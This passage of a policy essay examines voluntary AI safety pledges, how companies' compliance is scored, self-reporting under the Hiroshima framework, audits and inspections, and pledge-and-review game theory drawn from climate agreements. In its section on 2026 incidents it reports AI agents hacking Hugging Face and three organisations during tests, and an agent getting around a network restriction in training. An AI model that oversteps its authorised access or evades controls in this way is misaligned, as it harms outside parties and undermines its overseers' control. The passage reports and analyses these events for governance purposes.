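Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their pledges, which may not match what they did. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of their actions. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it and score zero. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

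The scores are also nearly two years out of date, and nobody has repeated the scoring with newer evidence. The table lists them alongside the two gradings of safety frameworks.

| Company | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
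| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D |

### Google's late report and xAI's missing one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and more detail later in April.

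In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (TIME, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model in question. It also told TIME that the Institute had received the model only after its release.

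Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public could already use the model, so early users could not consult it first. The Seoul text sets no date for reporting test results, so Google can argue that it kept that pledge. The delay is harder to defend under the White House promise of a report on each significant release, because the model was already public, but that promise sets no date either. A pledge to publish on the day of release would have made the delay a clear violation.

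A few months later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. It published the model card in August. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds. xAI had presented the draft as fulfilling its Seoul pledge, though it could argue that a draft is not binding.

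### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

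Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It replaced the old promise with regular reports on its models' risks and a published roadmap of safety goals. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize unexplained changes elsewhere, acknowledge that Anthropic explained this one at length.

Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it sounded, because version 2.2 of its policy already let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this kind of exception the general approach. Anthropic has since revised the policy further, reaching version 3.4 according to METR's *Published company policies*.

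Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments is debatable. It published the change and its reasons, as the text requires. But the permission to change course refers to "the evolving state of the science", whereas Anthropic's main reason was its competitors' behaviour. The commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has no exception for companies that are behind their competitors. The fairest reading is probably that Anthropic gave up this commitment but kept the one to disclose and explain changes.

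The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and both conditions for halting. The other two, Microsoft and G42, are not among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in model capabilities.

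The argument about competitors is a serious one, since a pause by one company might well achieve little, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies signed. Either they had not thought it through or they did not expect to have to give anything up so soon.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

During an evaluation of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

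OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that for two weeks it paused training aimed at deployment, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that it halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI on its decision to pause all other training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope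 in tests.

These pauses were expensive, and they are the best evidence so far that frontier developers will stop for safety reasons. It is less clear that they stopped because of a pledge. The strongest evidence that a pledge mattered is OpenAI's decision in August to pause any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had just said it could not rule out Astra reaching the "Critical" level in its framework, which requires safeguards at that level even during development. The pause roughly followed what the framework said the company would do.

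Most of the other pauses followed an incident rather than the crossing of a threshold. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause, so the promise was evidently not necessary. Embarrassment, legal risk and fear of a worse accident could explain much of what both companies did. They decided how long their pauses would last and did most of the reporting on them.

The incidents also showed why the Seoul text's loose wording on assessment during training matters. These agents harmed outsiders during training and testing, so assessing every model before deployment might not have stopped them from breaking into other people's computers.

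### How much of this was due to Seoul

The publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect of its own. METR found three safety frameworks to compare in August 2024 and listed eleven by early 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the opening of the Paris summit, which was the pledge's deadline. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks by chance, so the deadline at least made them publish sooner.

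The three frameworks that predate the Seoul summit are generally better than the later ones, which the summit most plausibly prompted. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind an average of 29%, compared with 16% for the nine companies that published later.

Comparing signatories with other companies gives only limited evidence about whether signing led companies to publish frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no framework, which is consistent with signing having an effect. But companies that already planned to publish a framework had more reason to sign, and six signatories published none.

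The White House scores also don't show whether pledging changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, average 74%, and the other ten companies average 41%. All six are large developers, and most have safety teams that they would probably have had without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did well because their existing practices already fit the commitments. They also searched for evidence from the start of 2023, so a company could get a point for something it did months before it signed in July.

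New laws have made later changes even harder to attribute to the Seoul summit. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to submit one to regulators, so a framework that appears in 2026 may have nothing to do with the summit. The summit's effect is easiest to see between May 2024 and February 2025.

On this evidence, Seoul probably produced or hastened between six and nine documents. There is little sign that it changed a decision about a model. Several kinds of evidence could show otherwise:

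- dated drafts, budgets or board papers showing that a company began work on its framework, or hired people for it, because of the pledge;
- accounts from safety staff of a test or safeguard that managers had refused before Seoul and approved afterwards;
- a comparison with similar developers that the governments did not invite to sign;
- a record of a delayed or cancelled release that the company traced to a threshold it had set to meet the pledge.

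Most of the evidence about what companies did after pledging is inside the companies. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories publish a report six months after any new pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but former employees and auditors could contradict false claims about what changed and when.

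## How progress is reported and reviewed

A pledge can be reviewed in four ways, which differ in who holds the evidence and who judges it. The cheapest is for companies to report on themselves, as in the six-month reports that Wang and colleagues propose. The parties to a pledge can also question each other, outsiders can grade what companies have published, or inspectors can examine the companies' models and records directly.

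| Kind of review | Who holds the evidence | Who judges | What it can detect | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | The company | Refusal to report, gaps that staff notice while writing | Whatever the company omits or gets wrong |
| Peer review | The company, which shares some of it | Other companies or governments | Vague or implausible answers | Faults that the peers share |
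| Outside assessment | Anyone, because it is public | Researchers, journalists, campaigners | Missing or late documents, weaker wording | Conduct that differs from the documents |
| Inspection | The company and the reviewer | Institutes, auditors, evaluators | Skipped tests, dangerous abilities, broken rules | Whatever lies outside the agreed access |

Inspection produces the best evidence, but a company has to trust the reviewer with unreleased models and trade secrets. Outside assessment, which doesn't require anyone's permission, produced the scores for safety frameworks and White House pledges.

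### The Hiroshima reports

The main self-reporting scheme for AI companies comes from the G7. Its members agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of what they called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), and in 2024 they asked the OECD to help monitor how companies applied it. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It works in five steps:

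1. An organisation fills in a questionnaire. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from safety testing to watermarks.
2. The organisation confirms that its answers are accurate.
3. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
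4. The OECD publishes the report in full under the organisation's name.
5. The organisation reports again within a year.

OECD staff do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows the OECD to delist an organisation that has acted differently from what it reported, but somebody else would probably have to discover that first. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* says the form takes three to four hours to fill in, which is very little for an account of how a large company manages risk.

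By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google reported in both years, Amazon only in 2025 and Cohere only in 2026. Most of the other organisations, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, do not build frontier models. Ten of the 2026 reports came from French organisations, compared with none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and its interest as host probably brought in participants, much as a host's interest does at the summits.

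Meta, xAI and Mistral had not reported by then, and neither had any Chinese developer. Self-reporting exposes this kind of failure well, since anyone can see who is missing. Meta and Mistral had even helped to shape the questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025).

The answers are less useful. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one focused on specific models and ten did both, so readers could not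 easily compare the reports.

The Hiroshima questionnaire contains the same questions for everyone, whereas the nuclear summits used free-form reports, but companies can still choose how much to disclose. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers of the largest models gave less specific information than others and pointed readers to documents they had already published, even though these developers had the staff to answer in detail and faced the most public scrutiny.

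Writing a report can still change how a company works. Ema and colleagues interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, and many said that reporting had made departments coordinate and had clarified who was responsible for what. This may be the best argument for self-reporting, because the benefit does not depend on anyone reading the report. However, most of the interviewees had drafted the reports, so they had some reason to think the work worthwhile.

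According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports because they fear it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a failed test could score below one that writes smoothly and admits nothing. But if customers and ministers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company gains little by reporting. A fairer ranking would give credit for disclosing a failure, which requires a judge who can recognise a serious disclosure.

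On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework. It covers AI agents and has separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or only use them (OECD, 2026). It also has more closed questions, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. That should make reports easier to compare, but Bogen and colleagues had found that questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" produced little information about what companies actually did. The OECD still does not verify the answers.

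More than 50 organisations promised at the launch to file a report using the new version. About 20 had done so by the end of November, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the rest are not strictly late, though it had asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

Less than three weeks after the launch, G7 leaders met at Évian. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Brookings observed, but the leaders were still interested in frontier AI. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its risks, including those to the financial sector, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. France had also invited executives from Meta and Mistral, so the leaders could have asked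 why neither company had reported. The OECD published 35 reports that autumn, so the scheme can survive without the leaders' attention, but it is less clear what would persuade non-participating companies to join.

### Did the summits review earlier pledges?

In peer review, parties that have made similar promises examine each other's progress. Foreign experts do something partly similar when they review nuclear sites through the IAEA, although they also get access to the sites. A peer knows the work and can recognise an evasive answer, but it may go easy on a fault it shares or be too hard on a rival. Companies that reviewed each other would have to exchange sensitive information, which could raise the antitrust problems that lawyers saw in the White House Accord.

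The Paris summit was the deadline for companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks, so it was the obvious place to start reviewing their progress. In the Paris statement, governments only took note of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. They could have gone through the list of signatories and asked each company without a published framework for an explanation. The New Delhi Declaration does not deal with frontier safety at all. Officials may have discussed progress in private, but neither declaration includes a finding on which companies had met their commitments.

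The interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues proposed would give governments a regular occasion for such a review. Countries in the Paris Agreement on climate already review their collective progress in a scheduled stocktake.

Partnership on AI has offered to do some of the reviewing from outside. In a post after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on the commitments from all four summits and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". It planned to hold regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and it planned to use two UN meetings in July to reflect on past achievements. It had also published *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* at New Delhi, after a year's work with other organisations on how outsiders should check AI systems.

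That report is about assurance in general. A commitment tracker would have to list each promise with its deadline, the evidence and a verdict. The Partnership's post gave no date for the first results and no method for reaching a verdict, so its own pledge has some of the same weaknesses as the pledges it would track. The method matters because many summit promises are vague, and Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed even about the simpler White House pledges. Anyone tracking the New Delhi commitments would first have to decide whether the companies had promised to publish their data on AI use.

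### Scientific panels

Two groups of scientists report to governments on AI risk. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Around a hundred experts contribute, with advice from a panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The experts summarise published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. New editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

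The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In July 2026 the panel presented its first annual report to governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers more topics than the safety report, including the economy, human rights and child safety. According to Brookings, participants at a policy discussion that month saw growing agreement about the risks across international forums, partly because of these two reports. Bengio helps lead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

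Neither body judges individual companies, and they lack the evidence to do it well. Research papers can show that a class of models helps people write malicious code, or that a kind of safeguard often fails. To check whether a particular company ran a test it had promised, the scientists would need that company's records.

They also avoid recommending policy. The UN panel's co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work as a source of evidence. This fear is reasonable, since the United States and China disagree about regulation but may both accept a finding about what a model can do. However, a government can welcome the whole report without changing its policies, because the panel has not asked it to do anything.

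The reports are more useful for judging whether pledges are enough to address the risk. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. If that rate continued for the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, agents could handle tasks roughly five to sixteen times as long. A company could keep every promise it made in New Delhi and still be less able to control its models by the Geneva summit.

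The UN panel also plans a shorter brief on how effective different governance instruments are. The brief could evaluate voluntary pledges as a method without naming any company. The panel's next annual report will feed into the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so the Swiss hosts could use the report.

### What inspectors could establish

Government testing institutes are best placed to find out what a model can do. They can ask it for help with a biological weapon or set it to break into a test network, and see whether the safeguards hold. They need the finished model before release, enough time, and preferably a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. Governments can also give their testers secret information about weapons, which few private evaluators could obtain.

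In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The following month, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Brookings points out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. It was unclear whether the people who run the tests would get this access. Early access is useful only if someone is responsible for testing the model and someone else has to act on the results.

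To find out whether a company follows its own rules, an external auditor needs internal documents, test logs and interviews with staff. The auditor can then check that the company ran the tests in its framework, that the right person approved a release, and that nobody changed a threshold the week before the release. The White House Accord requires only this kind of audit, which does not show whether the rules are any good.

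*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI address both how a system is built and deployed and the outcomes it produces. Checking only one can mislead. An auditor who reviewed only a company's procedure would pass a company that followed every step of a poor one and released a dangerous model. If a government institute tested only the finished model, it would pass a company that had skipped half its own tests and happened to release a harmless one.

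An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with nearly the same access as its staff. The evaluator could watch training runs, read internal warnings and see which ones managers overruled. This would cover the period that other reviews mostly miss, which includes evaluations like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several participants in a discussion Brookings organised in July 2026 wanted continuous assessment, partly because models keep changing.

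To be useful to outsiders, embedded evaluators need the right to report a serious problem without the company's permission. They also need some protection against losing their independence. After six months in the same office, they may come to like the people they review and share their assumptions, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

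### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Kim and colleagues favour third-party assessment as a way to prevent conflicts of interest. An outside assessor removes one conflict, that of employees grading their own work. But if the company chooses and pays the assessor, it creates another, because a strict assessor may lose next year's contract to a lenient one. The assessor therefore has a reason to be lenient even if the company never asks for it.

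The best evidence on auditor independence comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were occasionally checked with repeat measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was usually higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

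AI developers would be harder to audit this way. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measuring instrument, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities. Few organisations have the skill to test a frontier model, so there would also be few auditors to choose from at random. But companies could pay into a common fund, and a government or another body could assign the auditors, even before evaluators agree on how to measure these abilities.

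A non-profit that refuses payment still depends on the company for access, and its researchers may soften a report to make sure they can test the next model. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had promised to let testers publish freely. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its framework, which is more than most companies have done. The value of such an audit depends on who selects the auditor, what the auditor may see and who can read the findings. Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose much of this in their Hiroshima reports, including who carried out any audit, when, and what they found.

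### One claim through four reviews

Companies often claim to have tested a model before release. OpenAI, for example, says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o at different stages for several months before launch. It also names two private evaluators, METR and Apollo, that had tested another of its models. This is unusually specific for a self-report, but readers still cannot tell how long anyone spent testing the final version.

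Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer from earlier, releases a model in June and makes the same claim. Outside testers had an earlier version for six days in April. Corvane then trained the model for another month, and its staff repeated only half of the tests. One of the repeated tests showed that the model could break into a company's network, and a manager approved the release anyway.

**Self-report.** Corvane writes in its Hiroshima report that it tested the model before release. OECD staff confirm that the answer is there and the link works, then publish it. The claim is arguably true, even though half of the tests are missing. The employee who drafts the answer may notice this and tell somebody, but nobody outside the company would know.

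**Peer review.** At a meeting of signatories, the head of safety at Telmark, Corvane's rival, asks how long the outside testers had. She has run similar tests and knows six days is too short. She does not ask which version they tested, because Telmark also keeps training its models after outside testers leave.

**Outside assessment.** A researcher who compares the dates in Corvane's published safety report with the release date sees that outside testing ended in April, and can reasonably ask what changed in May. If Corvane publishes the report three weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, she can also show the delay. But she cannot find the network test, because Corvane left it out of the report.

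**Inspection.** A government institute could discover the hacking ability if it had access to the final version, but might find nothing if it received only the April version. An auditor with the test logs would see that staff had skipped half of the tests, though perhaps not until the annual audit in December. An embedded evaluator could have read the result in May and objected before the manager approved the release, but might not have been free to tell anyone outside Corvane, depending on what the evaluator had agreed to keep secret.

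## Why parties pledge little, and what makes pledges rise

Even a perfect inspector could only establish whether Corvane kept its promises. Corvane chose how much to promise, and a company that promises very little will pass almost any review. Companies and governments often have good reason to promise little, even when each would be better off if they all did a great deal.

### A game for five players

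Economists describe the problem with a public-goods game, in which each player gives up what it contributes and everyone shares the benefit. Suppose Corvane and four other AI developers each have 10 units of staff time to divide between their own products and safety work. A developer earns 1 from each unit it spends on its own products. Each unit of safety work is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including the one that does it, because a serious accident at one company would harm them all.

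A unit of safety work therefore costs one developer 1 and is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the group. Each developer's payoff is:

10 − (its own contribution) + 0.4 × (all five contributions added together)

If all five contribute everything, each ends up with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends up with 10. But whatever the others do, Corvane earns 1 from each unit it keeps and only 0.4 from each unit it contributes, so it gains 0.6 for every unit it holds back. If it keeps all 10 while the others contribute theirs, it gets 26. The other four have the same incentive, so all five contribute nothing and each ends up with 10.

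Pledging first does not help if a party can break its pledge without consequences. Corvane could promise 10 and give nothing or, if it dislikes breaking its word, promise 1 and give 1.

Commercial rivalry makes this worse. Suppose there is also a prize of 10 for launching first, which goes to the developer that spends least on safety, with ties broken at random.

| What the developers do | Corvane's payoff, no prize | Corvane's average payoff, with prize |
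|---|---|---|
| All five contribute everything | 20 | 22 |
| Corvane contributes nothing, the others everything | 26 | 36 |
| Nobody contributes | 10 | 12 |
| Corvane contributes everything, the others nothing | 4 | 4 |

Corvane now gains 14 instead of 6 by abandoning a group in which everyone contributes. It can also win the prize outright by holding back just one unit. If it contributes 9 while the others contribute 10, it gets 30.6, a gain of 8.6 instead of 0.6 from holding back that first unit. The developers as a group gain nothing from this, since one of them would have won the prize anyway.

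The prize also limits what review can achieve. If reviewers could impose a reputational loss worth 8 on Corvane, it would keep contributing in the first game, where it gains 6 by quitting, but not in the second.

Real races are less extreme, because a developer rarely knows how much time it will save by skipping a test, and some customers pay for safety. Some safety work also serves the developer's own interests. A company that guards its model weights is protecting its most valuable property, and would do so without a pledge. Voluntary pledges are therefore likely to include a lot of this kind of work, although pledging to do it changes developers' behavior the least.

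### What review changed in the laboratory

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2016) tested whether a review without penalties changes what people do, using 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five. In economic theory, such a review is "cheap talk" (Barrett 2015) and should have no effect, but earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when neither costs them money.

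Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. The students also had a separate fund, €19 in most groups, which they could lose but not contribute. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. The instructions did not mention climate change.

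The group had only 25 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to get past 50. Above 50, a red chip cost the student who gave it €1 and returned €0.45 to that student (€0.05 plus 2% of €20) and €2.25 to the group as a whole. Each student would take home €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if everyone contributed nothing.

Each group set a target, then each student made a pledge, and then the students contributed in two rounds. Everyone could see the others' choices after each stage, and neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions, one of them without review. In the other three, the students graded each other on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges in one version, between the two rounds of contributions in another, and after the second round in the third. The grades did not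 affect anyone's money.

In all four versions, the average pledge fell short of the target, and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Review raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Neither of the two earlier reviews had a statistically significant effect on what students gave. With the review at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without any review, a difference just short of significance. The average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%.

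A fall of that size would be valuable, and with only ten groups in most versions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Grades that came after the last contribution could only have influenced students who expected them. This suggests that the prospect of being judged on their actions may matter more to people than comments on a plan, although the evidence is too weak to support a firm conclusion.

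Barrett and Dannenberg also found that review led students to propose higher targets. Higher targets went with higher pledges, and students who saw high pledges expected more from the others and gave more themselves. High pledges were necessary for high contributions, but they were not enough when somebody gave very little in the first round, because the others then cut back in the second. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer had 1.66 such free riders on average, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups.

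In the final review, students who had pledged more got worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. That is fair, since the first group had broken a bigger promise, but it gives cautious players a reason to pledge low. Reviewers will have the same effect on companies and governments if they compare pledges with results without also criticising pledges that were too small.

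Governments face voters and will meet again, unlike students playing for a few euros. But there were only five students, and they could see exactly what everyone had given. Real negotiators seldom have either advantage.

### Harstad's model of the pledge

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), the economist Bård Harstad works out how large a pledge a self-interested party would make. He compares the Paris Agreement with its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which 37 countries accepted binding emission cuts after bargaining over them together. At Kyoto a country could make its cut depend on what the others offered, whereas before Paris each country submitted its own figure.

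The model's basic version has these assumptions:

- The parties are alike, apart from their starting levels of energy use and technology.
- Each unit that any party contributes is worth the same to all of them.
- A party's costs rise faster and faster as it contributes more.
- The parties keep their pledges, an assumption that Harstad later relaxes.
- In choosing its pledge, each party gives the others' interests some weight, *w*, compared with a weight of 1 for its own.

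Each party then pledges

x* = w (n − 1) α / β

where *x\** is what it promises beyond what it would have done anyway, *n* is the number of parties, *α* is the value to each party of a unit that another one contributes, and *β* measures how steeply costs rise. Under full bargaining *w* is 1, because each concession buys concessions from others. Under pledge and review it is smaller, and the pledge shrinks in proportion. With five parties and *α* equal to *β*, each would pledge 4 under full bargaining, but only 1 if *w* were a quarter.

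In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad 2022), parties give weight to each other's interests because they fear delay. Everyone has to approve the whole set of pledges, and a stingy pledge may lead another party to reject the set and restart the talks. If each party knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, it could pledge slightly less than they expected and still get approval, and pledges would fall to zero. Uncertainty about the others' patience makes a party pledge more. The model fits the talks before the Paris Agreement better than the later rounds, in which a government can file a new plan without anyone's approval.

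In the model, parties that can choose a modest pledge have less reason to stay out, so more of them join. The number of members settles at 1 + 2/*w*, rounded down. Full bargaining attracts only three members, who pledge 2 each, for a total of 6. If *w* is a quarter, nine join. They also pledge 2 each, because the larger membership makes up for the smaller weight, so the total is 18.

That result depends on having nine parties to recruit. If only five exist, as in the game above, all five join under the looser procedure, but each pledges only 1. The total is 5, less than the 6 that three members would have contributed under full bargaining. Yet the members still prefer the looser procedure, because the other two parties no longer free ride. Harstad finds that, more generally, committed countries tend to be willing to switch to pledge and review sooner than is best for the world.

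Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compare the same two kinds of agreement in a related model. They find that in a large set of economies, the Kyoto kind leaves some countries better off and none worse off, even though far fewer take part. Their result and Harstad's together suggest that the case for pledge and review is strongest when many parties matter but few would accept a stricter deal.

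### The Paris Agreement as a test

Nearly every country in the world joined the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. It is the largest real trial of pledge and review, and it works as a cycle:

1. Every five years each country files a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, with targets it has chosen itself. It has a duty to file the plan but no legal duty to achieve it.
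2. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the country's last one. This rule is the ratchet.
3. Countries report regularly on their progress. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them.
4. Every five years governments hold a global stocktake of what they have achieved together. The first ended in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

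This is much more than the AI summits have. A country knows when its next pledge is due and what it will have to report, whoever hosts that year's conference. But the stocktake assesses the world's collective progress, not each government's plan. It also isn't always clear whether a plan is ambitious. In the first round, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 40% from 1990 levels and the United States by 26–28% from 2005 levels, so comparing the two took a good deal of arithmetic.

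Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans under the Paris Agreement. By 30 September, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Those 60 made up 31% of the parties but produced about 63% of global emissions. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) counted eleven more plans in the official register by 4 November. By October 2026 about two thirds of countries had filed a plan, and nobody could fine the governments that had not.

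The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under President Trump. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under President Biden a few months later. The second took effect in January 2026. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

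### The projections

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100, both if countries fulfil their pledges and if they only continue their current policies.

| UNEP report | Warming if countries fulfil their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Most of the 0.3°C drop in projected warming under pledges in 2025 did not come from the ratchet. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, 0.1°C came from a change of method, and the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, leaving only about 0.1°C for everything else. A year later the projection had risen again. Anne Olhoff, the lead author, attributed this to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, Daily Sabah reported. Across two years in which most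 countries filed a new plan, the projection under pledges barely moved.

In the 2026 report, the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve appears to have narrowed largely because UNEP took the American pledge out of its calculations, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). When a party leaves, its unmet pledge is no longer counted, so the delivery record of those who stay looks better.

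Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares current climate pledges with the cuts needed for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, about a quarter to a third of that. Like the students in Magdeburg, governments have set a high target, pledged less than it requires and contributed even less than they pledged.

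### Pledges or cheaper solar panels?

Projected global warming was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. It has since fallen to 2.8°C under current policies, though it is harder to tell whether the pledges caused the drop.

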